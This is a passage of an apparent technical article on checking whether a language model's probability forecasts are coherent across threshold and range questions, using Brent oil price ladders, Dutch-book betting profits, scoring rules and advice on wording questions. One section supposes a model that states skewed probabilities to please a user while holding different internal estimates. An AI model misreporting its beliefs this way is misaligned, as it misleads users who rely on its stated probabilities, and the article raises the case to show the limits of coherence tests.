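# Testing whether a language model's probabilities fit together across thresholds and ranges of one quantity

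## What a threshold ladder is and what probability theory requires of the answers

A threshold ladder is a set of yes-or-no questions about one quantity, ordered by threshold. When a language model gives a probability for each question, those probabilities constrain one another because the questions overlap in a known way. A tester can therefore find some errors before anyone knows the quantity's actual value.

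Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, settled at 91.63 dollars a barrel on December 4, 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Oil falls after US employment declines, crude inventories build* (2026). Morningstar's *Front Month ICE Brent Crude Rose 2.07% to Settle at $96.57* (2026) lists the year's lowest settlement as 59.96 dollars, in January, and its highest as 118.35, at the end of March. A ladder on the price at the end of 2027 could therefore have four threshold questions, called rungs here, at 60, 70, 80 and 90 dollars. The first rung would be "Will a barrel cost at least 60 dollars on the last trading day of 2027?", and the others would replace 60 with 70, 80 and 90. Suppose a model answers 0.90, 0.76, 0.55 and 0.34.

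All four answers concern the same unknown number. Write X for the price and P(X ≥ x) for the probability that it reaches some level x. As x rises, this probability falls along a curve from one towards zero, and each rung fixes the height of the curve at one point. Subtracting neighbouring rungs gives the probability of the range between them:

| Price at the end of 2027 (dollars) | Probability implied by the rungs |
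|---|---|
| below 60 | 1 − 0.90 = 0.10 |
| 60 to below 70 | 0.90 − 0.76 = 0.14 |
| 70 to below 80 | 0.76 − 0.55 = 0.21 |
| 80 to below 90 | 0.55 − 0.34 = 0.21 |
| 90 or more | 0.34 |

So the four answers trace a single, rather coarse, probability distribution.

You can build a ladder for almost any numerical forecast. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) starts from published forecasting questions, such as whether a coming Spider-Man film will score 95% or higher on Rotten Tomatoes, and treats each as an event of the form "the eventual rating is at least 95". Adding a few more thresholds for the same film would make a ladder. The thresholds can also be dates, as in a deadline ladder on whether an event will happen by March, by June or by December. Later dates are the easier rungs, because anything that happens by March has also happened by June.

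### The two rules

The first rule is monotonicity. Whenever b is above a,

P(X ≥ b) ≤ P(X ≥ a).

Every price of at least 90 dollars is also at least 80 dollars, so the 90-dollar rung cannot be more probable than the 80-dollar rung. If a model gave 0.55 to the 80-dollar rung and 0.58 to the 90-dollar rung, its answers would violate monotonicity by 0.03.

The second rule, additivity, concerns range questions, which ask whether the quantity falls between two neighbouring thresholds:

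P(a ≤ X < b) = P(X ≥ a) − P(X ≥ b).

On the oil ladder, the range from 70 to 80 dollars should get a probability of 0.21. If the model answers 0.30 when asked about that range separately, the additivity violation is 0.09. The probabilities of all the ranges, including the open-ended tails at the bottom and top, must also sum to one.

Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti’s early contributions*, points out that monotonicity follows from additivity. The lower rung's probability is the upper rung's plus that of the range between them, and the range cannot have a negative probability. Range questions are still needed to test additivity, because answers about the rungs alone can only violate monotonicity. Any sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that never rises fits some distribution, in which each range's probability is the difference between its two rungs.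 If the model is also asked about a range, its answer can be checked against that difference.

The resulting errors can be hard to notice. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, the economists Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models where a stock's next daily return would fall, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. In one particularly bad set of answers, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to the range from −1 to 0, 0.3833 to the range from 0 to 1, and 0.8167 to the whole range from −1 to 1. None of these figures looks odd by itself, but the first two add up to only 0.7833.

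Checking only that the probabilities sum to one would also miss some errors. Suppose the oil model, besides its rung answers, gives the four ranges below 90 dollars probabilities of 0.10, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.21. With the 0.34 for the top rung, these sum to one. But the rung answers imply 0.14 for the second range and 0.21 for the third, so each of those two figures is off by 0.07.

It also matters whether the model can see its earlier answers. In separate-session asking, the tester puts each question in a new conversation, so the answers fit together only if the model gives compatible probabilities each time. Filbry and colleagues use both this method and a single chat containing all the questions. They regard the single chat as testing a weaker hypothesis, that the model stays consistent within one context.

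### Coherence and the bettor

A set of answers is coherent when some single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, puts this geometrically, and a ladder makes the picture easy to draw. The oil price must land in one of the five ranges in the table, and wherever it lands it settles all four rungs at once. Code yes as 1 and no as 0, and list the rungs from 60 to 90:

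- below 60: (0, 0, 0, 0)
- 60 to below 70: (1, 0, 0, 0)
- 70 to below 80: (1, 1, 0, 0)
- 80 to below 90: (1, 1, 1, 0)
- 90 or more: (1, 1, 1, 1)

The coherent answers are exactly the weighted averages of these rows, with the probabilities of the five ranges as the weights. Weights of 0.10, 0.14, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.34 give 0.90, 0.76, 0.55 and 0.34. No weights give 0.90, 0.76, 0.55 and 0.58, because the last entry in every row is at most as large as the one before it, so the same is true of every weighted average.

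The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti reached the same idea through betting. In a 1931 essay, he imagined a bookmaker who names a price for each event and must accept any bet at that price, for or against the event. De Finetti's theorem is that the stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no set of bets against them wins in every outcome. Philosophers call such a winning set a Dutch book.

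The faulty ladder illustrates one half of the theorem. A bettor buys a ticket for 55 cents that pays one dollar if oil reaches 80, and sells a ticket for 58 cents that pays one dollar if oil reaches 90, which leaves the bettor 3 cents ahead. If oil stays below 80, neither ticket pays and the bettor keeps the 3 cents. If oil reaches 90, both tickets pay, the payments cancel, and the bettor still keeps the 3 cents. If oil reaches 80 but not 90, only the ticket the bettor bought pays, and the bettor gains 1.03 dollars.

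The converse follows from a short argument about averages. If the prices come from a probability distribution, every bet at those prices has an expected gain of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination with an expected gain of zero cannot make money in every outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits Lehman and Kemeny with independent proofs of this converse in 1955. De Finetti, in Maggis's translation, called the calculus of probability "the mathematical theory that teaches us to be coherent".

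Andrews and Sarkar use the theorem to measure incoherence. Their quantity, the guaranteed betting profit, is the most that someone betting against the stated probabilities could be sure of winning, per unit of total stake. It is zero exactly when the answers are coherent. The bets are imaginary and serve only to detect whether any distribution fits the answers. The test therefore largely avoids an old philosophical dispute over whether exposure to a sure loss makes a person irrational when, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, the person can simply refuse to bet. Adding questions can raise the profit but never lower it, so a model's answers may look coherent on four rungs and fail once questions about ranges are added.

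### Scores that need outcomes

A tester can compute coherence from the model's answers alone, whereas the usual ways of grading a forecaster compare its probabilities with what happened.

Calibration error is the average gap between a stated probability and the frequency with which events given that probability occur. Kato writes it as

E|F − Pr(Z = 1 | F)|,

where F is the stated probability and Z is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The inner term, Pr(Z = 1 | F), is the frequency of the event among cases that received the same F, and E takes the average over cases. Say a model states 0.7 on a hundred questions, of which 60 come true, and 0.2 on another hundred, of which 25 come true. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the calibration error is 0.075. One ladder is far too little for such a calculation. A single closing price decides all of its rungs together, so they do not count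 as independent trials, and a tester needs ladders on many different quantities.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better. If oil ends 2027 at 84 dollars, the first three rungs come true and the fourth does not, and the model's squared errors are 0.01, 0.0576, 0.2025 and 0.1156, for a Brier score of about 0.096. The score has a property that matters for honesty. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, explain that Brier was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play to advantage. Suppose a forecaster takes an event to have probability q but states p. The expected score is then

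(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, and it vanishes when p equals q. Statisticians call scores with this feature strictly proper.

For a whole distribution the counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Let G(x) be the stated probability that the quantity is at most x, and let y be the value that actually occurs. Then

CRPS(G, y) = ∫ (G(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx,

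where 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. The expression inside the integral is a Brier score for the threshold x, so the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds. It makes no difference that a ladder has "at least" questions where G has "at most", since swapping yes for no leaves the squared error unchanged. A ladder gives a rough version of the integral. Multiplying the four squared errors above by the ten-dollar spacing and adding them up gives about 3.9 dollars, leaving aside prices far below 60 or above 90.

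The upper tail of a forecast can reverse a comparison between models. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had models forecast the course of simulated strategy games, using both yes-or-no questions and questions about the amounts themselves. More capable models did better by the Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and forecast quality, but worse by the CRPS at the longest horizon, with a correlation of −0.42. The stronger models had extrapolated growth that later stopped, so the upper ends of their distributions were too high. A question with one conventional threshold seldom tests that region, and a ladder whose top rung is too low misses it too.

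### Coherent, calibrated, accurate, honest

Answers can have one of these properties without another more easily than the everyday meanings of the words suggest. A model that is certain oil will end 2027 at exactly 150 dollars gives every rung a probability of one, and its answers are coherent but very probably useless. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a forecaster who is sure that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 percent.

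A model can also be calibrated without being coherent, as a simple construction from Kato shows when adapted to oil prices. Suppose the price turns out to be at least 80 dollars on half of many occasions. Each time, someone asks a model for the probability that the price will be at least 80 and, separately, the probability that it will be below 80. The model answers the first question with 1 or 0 and is always right. It always answers the second with 0.5. Both sets of answers are calibrated, since the price is below 80 on half the occasions. Yet the two answers sum to 1.5 or 0.5 each time, while coherence requires them to sum to 1.

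Accuracy, meaning closeness to the outcomes, is different from calibration. Suppose half of all events happen. A forecaster who gives every event 0.5 has a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.25. One who gives 0.95 to the events that happen and 0.05 to those that don't has a calibration error of 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.0025. The second forecaster is preferable despite the larger calibration error, because the forecasts are much closer to the outcomes. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, note that a forecaster who always states the overall frequency is perfectly calibrated but tells the user nothing about which cases differ.

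The same holds for full distributions. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated two weather forecasters on 10,000 occasions. One knew the current state of the weather, and the other, called climatological, knew only the long-run record. Both passed the standard calibration check, but the first forecaster's distributions were narrower and so more informative.

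A model is honest if the probabilities it states match its internal estimates, whether or not those estimates are accurate. If a model internally puts the chance of 80-dollar oil at 0.55 and states 0.55, it is honest even if the price then falls to 40. Suppose it keeps the same internal estimates but, for a user hoping for cheap fuel, states 0.80, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.15 for the four rungs. Those numbers fall in order and fit a valid distribution, so they would pass any coherence check. Andrews and Sarkar note that coherence is a property of responses, which may or may not match a model's "true" beliefs in any meaningful sense.

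### When the outcome is missing

A tester with many known outcomes could measure calibration and accuracy directly and would have less need of ladders. Often no outcomes are available. Kato lists the usual reasons: outcomes are costly to collect, they arrive weeks later or never, some questions have no single right answer, and people write new questions faster than anyone can build evaluation sets with known answers.

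Coherence tests are most clearly useful for long-range forecasts, because they don't need the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar asked a model about a stock's return on a single trading day two, five and ten years ahead, and could compute the guaranteed betting profit from its answers immediately. A Brier score, like any strictly proper score, needs the outcome, so scoring the ten-year forecast would take a decade. Some forecasts may never be scored, because the probabilities were conditional on the stock still being listed on that day, and if the company has disappeared by then, there is no return to settle the forecast.

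That leaves the fit between the answers, and how useful it is depends on facts about models that can't be derived from the definitions. We would need to know how often models break the two rules, by how much, and whether breaking them predicts calibration error or forecasts that prove poor once outcomes are known. We would also need to know whether a perfect fit among a model's answers to a ten-year question is any reason to think they match its internal estimates.

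## Writing the questions and scoring the answers

A violation on a threshold ladder is an error only if the questions overlap exactly as the tester assumes. Much of the work goes into wording the questions, because a careless phrase can make a sensible forecast look contradictory.

Take the oil ladder again, with a less orderly set of answers. A tester asks a model seven questions about the price of Brent crude on the last trading day of 2027, each in a separate session, and gets these probabilities:

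| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| at least 60 dollars | 0.80 |
| at least 70 dollars | 0.55 |
| at least 80 dollars | 0.60 |
| at least 90 dollars | 0.20 |
| 60 to below 70 dollars | 0.30 |
| 70 to below 80 dollars | 0.20 |
| 80 to below 90 dollars | 0.25 |

The 80-dollar rung has a higher probability than the 70-dollar rung, which violates monotonicity. The ranges disagree with the rungs too, and by more.

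### Choosing the quantity and spacing the rungs

All the rungs of a ladder need to use the same quantity and be settled by the same source. "The price of oil" is too vague, since there are several benchmarks, and Brent futures for several delivery months trade on the same day. A usable question names the contract, the exchange whose settlement price counts, and the date. Suppose the 80-dollar rung depends on a futures price and the 90-dollar rung on a spot price from another source. If futures are at 79 and spot is at 91, the 90-dollar rung comes true and the 80-dollar rung doesn't. A model could then give the 90-dollar rung the higher probability without contradicting itself.

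The thresholds should cover the values the quantity could plausibly take and extend somewhat above them. Brent settled above 118 dollars in 2026, so a real test for 2027 would include thresholds well above 90 dollars. The example stops at 90 to keep the arithmetic short.

Spacing also affects how often a model fails. With rungs at 80 and 81 dollars, the correct probabilities might differ by only 0.02, and an error of 0.03 in either answer could reverse their order. With rungs at 80 and 90, the same error probably would not. A violation rate therefore means little unless the reader knows the spacing. Monotonicity does not require equal steps, and in the ten six-rung ladders that Filbry and colleagues use, the steps differ even within a ladder. Their Bitcoin rungs rise by 10,000 dollars at a time up to 110,000, and by 5,000 after that.

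The next questions to write are range questions and complements. A complement asks about the opposite of a rung ("Will a barrel cost less than 60 dollars?"), and the two answers should sum to one. How many of these questions to add depends on the budget. Andrews and Sarkar use four ranges for stock returns and ask about every event that these ranges can form. Four ranges have 16 combinations, and leaving out the impossible event and the certain one gives 14 questions. Doing the same with the five oil ranges would take 30 questions, many of them strange ("below 60, or between 70 and 80"), while asking only about the rungs and the bounded ranges takes seven.

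Language models can write the extra questions. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) prompt Claude Opus 4.7 to write three things for each question they take from ForecastBench, a public benchmark of forecasting questions: its complement, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a chain of increasingly general events. In their example of a chain, a candidate who wins an election by at least 5 percent has also won by at least 1 percent.

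The generated questions then need checking. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use another model call to check each group and reject it if the questions lack the intended relation. They found it hard to make the detailed resolution rules match the combined event, and thought only the newest models of the time could do it.

### Traps in the wording

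Unlike "above 80", "at least 80" includes a price of exactly 80 dollars. This hardly matters for oil, because a ten-dollar range contains a thousand one-cent prices. If the whole range has a probability of 0.20, a single price has a probability of roughly 0.0002. The wording matters more for film ratings. Rotten Tomatoes reports whole percentages, so "above 95" is the same event as "at least 96". The Spider-Man ladder of Filbry and colleagues has rungs at both 95 and 96, and uses "or higher" throughout. A tester who used "above" at 95 and "at least" at 96 would have asked the same question twice. Range questions need similar care, because "between 70 and 80" leaves it unclear whether 80 counts.

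The price on one day is a different quantity from the highest price of the year. Brent settled above 100 dollars at the end of March 2026 but below 95 on December 4. A ladder that mixed the two wordings could therefore include a true statement that the year's highest price was above 100 dollars and a false statement that the December 4 price was above 95.

Two questions meant to describe the same event can easily describe slightly different ones. Filbry and colleagues also test whether models give the same probability to two descriptions of one event. In one of their pairs, the first question is whether Nvidia's stock will close below 100 dollars on any day in 2026, and the second is whether it will dip under 100 at least once during the year. The stock could dip at noon and recover by the close, so the second event is slightly more likely, and a model that gives it a slightly higher probability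 has not made a mistake.

Threshold questions can ask about "any day" if they all do, because the quantity is then the year's highest or lowest price. The range questions then have to ask about that same quantity. The probability that oil reaches 80 on some day, minus the probability that it reaches 90 on some day, is the probability that the year's *highest* price falls between 80 and 90. "Will oil trade between 80 and 90 on any day?" doesn't match this, because a price that rises to 110 will usually pass through that range too.

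Deadline ladders have the same problem. Subtracting the probability of "by March" from that of "by June" gives the probability that the *first* occurrence comes between the two dates. If the event can happen more than once, such as a hurricane reaching the coast, a question about April to June also covers cases where it has already happened by March and happens again.

Small mismatches in dates or wording can keep two questions from being exact complements. One pair that Filbry and colleagues use asks whether Bitcoin will trade above 120,000 dollars "before August 1, 2026" and whether it will stay at or below that price "through August 1, 2026". If Bitcoin first passed the threshold on August 1, both answers would be no. Another pair asks whether Elon Musk will be removed as Tesla's chief executive before 2027 and whether he will still hold the post on January 1, 2027. If he resigned voluntarily,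 both answers would arguably be no. A single question's title can also conflict with its resolution rules. A sample question that Paleka and colleagues print asks whether SpaceX will land people on Mars "before 2030", but its rules accept a landing up to December 31, 2030.

Every rung must state the same conditions. Suppose a stock has a 0.80 chance of still trading in ten years. If it does, its return on a certain day has a 0.70 chance of passing a low threshold and a 0.60 chance of passing a higher one. If only the harder question includes "assuming the stock still trades", the correct answers are 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56 for the easier rung and 0.60 for the harder one, which looks like a violation of 0.04. Andrews and Sarkar avoid this in their long-range questions by repeating the survival condition every time and telling the model to give no probability to delisting. Delisting would then cancel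 every bet, so the usual rules still apply.

A tester can catch most of these problems by listing the possible outcomes, including awkward ones, before asking any questions, and marking each question yes or no for each outcome. The rungs are properly nested if no outcome makes a harder rung true and an easier one false. If there is an awkward outcome, the tester can reword the questions or keep the outcome on the list. For the Bitcoin pair, the list would be (yes, no), (no, yes) and (no, no), so the two probabilities are inconsistent only if they sum to more than one.

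When in doubt, keeping the extra outcome is safer. Kato points out that assuming too weak a relation can only lower the measured incoherence, whereas assuming a wrong one makes a statistically valid test refute the wrong thing. Once the outcomes are known, they provide another check on the assumed relation. Kotawala (2026), in *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent*, scored groups of questions about A, B and "A or B", and concluded that a small fraction of the groups had resolved in ways that contradicted the assumed logic.

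### Counting and measuring violations

The simplest score is the share of rung pairs in the wrong order. The oil ladder has three neighbouring pairs, of which one is wrong, so the share is one third. Comparing every rung with every other gives six pairs, of which one is still wrong, so the share drops to one sixth. Filbry and colleagues compare all pairs and record a violation for the whole ladder if any pair is wrong, so this ladder would fail. They deliberately ignore the size of violations, arguing that once a bet is sure to win, multiplying the stakes can make the winnings as large as one likes. That is true, but a cap on the total stake removes the difficulty, and ignoring size means that a reversal of 0.01 counts the same as one of 0.60.

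The mean size of violation is the average amount by which the harder rung's probability exceeds the easier one's, counting correctly ordered pairs as zero. For the three pairs of neighbouring oil rungs, it is 0.05 / 3, or about 0.017.

Yuan and colleagues measure nested chains by the size of the violation too, but for complements and sets of alternatives they square the difference between the sum and one. Suppose the tester had also asked about a price below 60 dollars and the model had given 0.20. That agrees with the 0.80 for the lowest threshold. But the probabilities for the five non-overlapping ranges, including "at least 90", would sum to 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 1.15, for a squared error of 0.0225. Squared errors and plain sizes are on different scales, so they should not be averaged together.

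The additivity gap compares each range answer with the difference of its two rungs:

| Range (dollars) | Stated | Implied by the rungs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 to below 70 | 0.30 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 70 to below 80 | 0.20 | −0.05 | +0.25 |
| 80 to below 90 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The average absolute gap is 0.15. The signed gaps partly cancel and sum to 0.15, which is exactly the amount by which the total probability of the five ranges above exceeds one. The monotonicity violation is in the middle row, where the rungs imply a negative probability, so no answer to the range question could close the gap completely.

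### Distance to the nearest coherent answers

Each of these scores covers one relation at a time, but the same answer often appears in several. For example, the 0.60 for the 80-dollar threshold is too high for the ranges on both sides of it. A distance score assesses all the answers together by finding the coherent set that requires the least change, which can be measured in different ways.

One choice is to add up the changes. Here the smallest possible total is 0.30, which a tester can reach by changing three of the seven answers. Kato uses a weighted version, which with equal weights gives 0.30 / 7, or 0.043 per answer.

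Kotawala measures straight-line distance instead, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This measure favours several small changes over one large one. For the oil answers, the distance is about 0.169. If a relation joins *n* answers, its gap is at most √n times the distance. The 70-to-80 relation joins three answers, so its gap can be at most about 0.29, and it is actually 0.25.

A third possibility is to minimize the largest change to any one answer, however many answers have to change. For the oil answers, that minimum is 1/12, or about 0.083, which is also the guaranteed betting profit.

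### The profit as a linear program

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a quantity when everything involved is a sum of the unknowns times fixed numbers. Andrews and Sarkar write the bettor's problem this way. Number the questions i and the possible outcomes j. Let pᵢ be the model's answer to question i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if outcome j makes the answer yes and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for every question, positive to buy a ticket and negative to sell one. The program is

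maximise t

subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j,

and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Each line of the first constraint gives the bettor's gain in one outcome, so t is the gain in the worst outcome. The second constraint limits the total stake to one unit. It uses absolute values, which are not linear, but splitting each stake into a nonnegative amount bought and a nonnegative amount sold makes it linear. The oil ladder has seven questions and five outcomes, so any standard solver handles it instantly.

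With the four rungs alone, the bettor does best by buying half a unit of "at least 70" at 0.55 and selling half a unit of "at least 80" at 0.60. The amounts are halves because their total may not exceed one unit. As with the reversed rungs in the previous section, the bettor is sure to keep the difference in price, which is (0.60 - 0.55) / 2 = 0.025 for half a unit.

The range questions allow a better bet. The bettor buys "at least 70" at 0.55, sells "at least 80" at 0.60 and sells "70 to below 80" at 0.20, with a third of a unit on each. The initial income is

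(0.60 + 0.20 − 0.55) / 3 = 0.25 / 3 = 1/12.

If oil ends below 70 dollars, no ticket pays. If it ends at 70 or more, the bought ticket pays, and so does exactly one of the two sold tickets, so the payments cancel. The bettor keeps 1/12 in every case. The stock-return answers in the previous section, where two halves added up to less than the whole, allow a bet with the same structure. Andrews and Sarkar give its profit as 0.0111.

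How can a tester know that no cleverer bet exists? Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, whose best value is the same. Here the dual looks for a probability distribution over the outcomes that keeps the largest single correction as small as possible:

minimise s

subject to |Σⱼ Mᵢⱼπⱼ − pᵢ| ≤ s for every question i,

where the πⱼ are the probabilities of the outcomes and sum to one.

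Suppose some coherent set of answers lies within s of the model's answers on every question. If those coherent probabilities were correct, each unit staked would gain at most s on average, and the bettor has only one unit to stake. A bet's worst result cannot be better than its average result, so the guaranteed profit is at most s. The minimax theorem shows that the best bet reaches this limit. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, proves the result in a few lines and credits it to earlier work, including a 2015 paper by De Bona and Finger.

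For the oil answers, this coherent set settles the matter (figures rounded to three decimals):

| Question | Stated | Coherent alternative | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| at least 60 | 0.80 | 0.870 | +0.070 |
| at least 70 | 0.55 | 0.633 | +0.083 |
| at least 80 | 0.60 | 0.517 | −0.083 |
| at least 90 | 0.20 | 0.230 | +0.030 |
| 60 to below 70 | 0.30 | 0.237 | −0.063 |
| 70 to below 80 | 0.20 | 0.117 | −0.083 |
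| 80 to below 90 | 0.25 | 0.287 | +0.037 |

No answer changes by more than 1/12, so no bet can guarantee more than 1/12, and the three-ticket bet is the best possible. Only the three answers in that bet change by the full 1/12. Several other coherent sets do equally well, and the later discussion of repairs covers how to choose among them. The tester cannot tell from the dual which of the three answers was mistaken.

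A different limit on stakes leads to a different bet. The first distance above, which sums the changes, corresponds to a bettor who may stake up to one unit on *each* question. That bettor buys "at least 60" and sells "60 to below 70", "70 to below 80" and "at least 80", earning 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.60 − 0.80 = 0.30. With a limit of one unit in total, the same four tickets would earn only 0.075, less than the three-ticket bet.

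Dragonevskiy ranks bettors by how many questions they may combine and shows that bettors with a lower limit find only the contradictions that fit within it. On the oil answers, a bettor can make at most 0.025 with two tickets, and a third raises the profit to 0.083. For arbitrary sets of logically related questions, full coherence is extremely hard to check because the number of possible outcomes can double with each added question. Ladders are easier to check because *n* rungs create only *n* + 1 outcomes.

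### Rounding, repeated answers and tolerance

Rounding can make coherent probabilities incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar ask for four decimal places and calculate that rounding then creates a profit of at most 0.00005. This limit follows from the dual, because rounding to four places leaves every answer within 0.00005 of its coherent original. The limit is 0.005 for two decimal places and 0.025 for answers rounded to the nearest 0.05.

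The last figure matters in practice because models tend to give round numbers. Nearly all the example answers that Filbry and colleagues print are multiples of 5 percent, as are all seven oil answers. The profit from the rungs alone is exactly at the limit of 0.025, while the 0.083 from the full set is far above it.

Rounding explains the reversed rungs even less well than that comparison suggests, because a fixed rounding rule can make two rungs equal but cannot reverse them. To get the oil answers from matching estimates, the model would have to round inconsistently, say from 0.57 down to 0.55 in one conversation and up to 0.60 in another. Consistent rounding can produce additivity gaps, though. Rungs of 0.57 and 0.33 and a range of 0.24 fit together, but rounded to the nearest 0.05 they become 0.55, 0.35 and 0.25, which leaves a gap of 0.05.

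Answers also vary when a tester repeats the question. Suppose a model gives the 70- and 80-dollar rungs probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 the first time, and 0.61 and 0.58 the second. The profits are 0.025 and zero, which average 0.0125. Averaging the answers first gives 0.58 and 0.59, and a profit of 0.005. Andrews and Sarkar note that averaging first can never give a higher score than averaging the separate scores. In their main experiments, they score each of five passes separately and average the results. This matches what users experience, since most people ask once. Averaging the answers first is better for checking whether a contradiction persists after random variation is removed.

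Estimates can vary widely when testers ask for a plain yes or no many times and use the share of yes answers as the probability. Kotawala observes that such estimates are generally incoherent even if the underlying probabilities fit together. Suppose the true chance of a yes is 0.5 for one threshold and 0.4 for the next, harder one, and the tester samples each ten times. The harder threshold will get the higher estimate about one time in four.

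Some tolerance is therefore sensible. Paleka and colleagues count a group of answers as failed only if its score reaches 0.01, and they use a different kind of betting profit. Their bettor trades with a market maker who changes the price as the bettor buys, according to a logarithmic rule, so the profit is finite without a limit on stakes. For two answers p and q that ought to be equal, the profit is

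−2 log(√(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))).

The same formula can score two thresholds whose probabilities are in the wrong order. The oil model's probabilities of 0.55 and 0.60 score about 0.0026, which passes because it is below the cutoff of 0.01. A model that gives 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its complement would score roughly 0.01.

This score is stricter near zero and one. If the easier rung gets 0.03 and the harder one 0.08, the reversal is again 0.05, but the score is 0.013 and the pair fails. Paleka and colleagues defend the difference with two complement pairs, 0.5 with 0.6 and 0.89 with 0.01. Each pair's sum is 0.10 away from 1, so a score that is linear in the size of the miss, such as the capped profit, is the same for both (0.05), although few people would consider them equally bad. The logarithmic profit is about 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The logarithmic profit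 seems preferable for ladders that reach far into the tails, where the correct probabilities are small and a difference of 0.05 can be most of the forecast.

They also offer a statistical score. It imagines a forecaster who runs a perfect simulation of the world 400 times and reports how often the event occurred. Such a forecaster would be slightly inconsistent by chance, so the score divides the violation by the typical size of that chance error. For an easier rung p and a harder rung q with q > p, it is

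(q − p) / √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. Scores above 0.129 count as violations. The oil pair scores 0.07 and passes, and the pair near zero scores 0.16 and fails, the same verdicts as before.

### Comparing ladders of different sizes

A profit of 0.03 on one ladder and 0.06 on another does not mean that the second set of answers is worse, unless the two ladders have the same structure. The oil ladder itself shows how much depends on the questions:

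| Score | Four rungs | Rungs and ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Total change needed | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.035 | 0.169 |
| Guaranteed betting profit | 0.025 | 0.083 |

The model and its rung answers are the same in both columns. The second simply includes three more questions.

Adding questions to a ladder never lowers the score, which is the bettor's profit, but replacing coarse ranges with finer ones can. If the probabilities for five non-overlapping ranges sum to 1.15, a bettor can sell a fifth of a unit of each and keep 0.03. If another tester cuts every range in two and the ten new probabilities also sum to 1.15, the same bet spreads one unit over ten tickets and earns 0.015.

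It is better to score unrelated ladders separately and average the scores than to pool them. The profit equals the largest correction needed, so the profit on two ladders with no logical connection is the higher of their two separate profits, as Andrews and Sarkar note for questions about two different stocks. A pooled score for twenty ladders would therefore describe only the worst of them.

If one model refuses a range question, its six remaining answers may look more coherent than another model's seven because there are fewer of them. Andrews and Sarkar repeat a query after a refusal or a malformed reply. To test whether tightly connected questions cause more incoherence than loosely connected ones, they also use the same number of questions in both sets. The safest comparison gives every model the same ladder and scores only the questions that all the models answered.

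### Flat answers

A model that answers 0.5 to every threshold question passes the monotonicity test, because its probabilities never rise as the threshold increases. Every score based on those questions alone is zero. A distribution can fit these answers, but it is absurd for oil because it gives a 0.5 chance of a price below 60 dollars, a 0.5 chance of 90 or more, and no chance of anything between. Complement questions don't expose the problem, because 0.5 and 0.5 sum to one.

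Range questions can expose the problem. If the rungs are flat, coherence requires every range between them to have a probability of zero. Suppose the model gives each of the three ranges 0.10. A bettor can then buy "at least 60" and sell the three ranges and "at least 90", staking a fifth of a unit on each, for a sure profit of (0.30 + 0.50 − 0.50) / 5 = 0.06. If the model answers 0.5 to the range questions too, the profit rises to 0.30. But a model that gives the ranges zero is coherent, so no betting score will detect the problem. To reveal it, a tester could add a rung whose answer is practically certain, such as "at least 1 dollar". An answer of 0.5 would still be coherent but clearly wrong.

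Something similar can happen when a model sees the whole ladder at once and fills in a standard sequence. Suppose it gives 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 to rungs at 60, 70, 80 and 90 dollars, and in another conversation gives the same four numbers to rungs at 70, 80, 90 and 100. Each ladder is coherent, but together they assign both 0.7 and 0.9 to a price of at least 70, which is worth a profit of 0.10. This breaks what Dragonevskiy calls the law of one price, the requirement that the same event should have the same probability wherever the question appears. Overlapping ladders are an easy way to test it.

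Real models have given coherent but uninformative answers. When Dragonevskiy trained small models to avoid losing bets, half the runs collapsed into uninformative answers until the training also rewarded calibration. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, showed almost no measurable incoherence but was nearly certain on most items. On a ladder, such a model might answer 1, 1, 1 and 0 to the four rungs, which is coherent and amounts to near-certainty that oil will end between 80 and 90 dollars. A tester who reports a low profit should therefore also report the answers' spread, including how much they change from rung to rung and how many are close to zero or one.

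## How often models break the rules

Language models often break the rules when testers ask each question in a separate session. Published failure rates range from a few percent to well over half, partly because models differ and partly because testers count failures differently.

### Tests on thresholds

Filbry and colleagues ran the test closest to a plain threshold ladder. They used ten ladders of six rungs each, covering quantities such as Nvidia's lowest closing price in 2026, attendance at Major League Baseball games, China's youth unemployment rate, and the share of Ukraine's eastern Donbass region under Russian control. They asked the model about each rung in a new chat and told it to reply with a single number between 0 and 1. They tested three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model from 2025; Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model from 2026 with public weights; and Qwen 2.5 32B,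 a 2024 Alibaba model with no separate reasoning stage.

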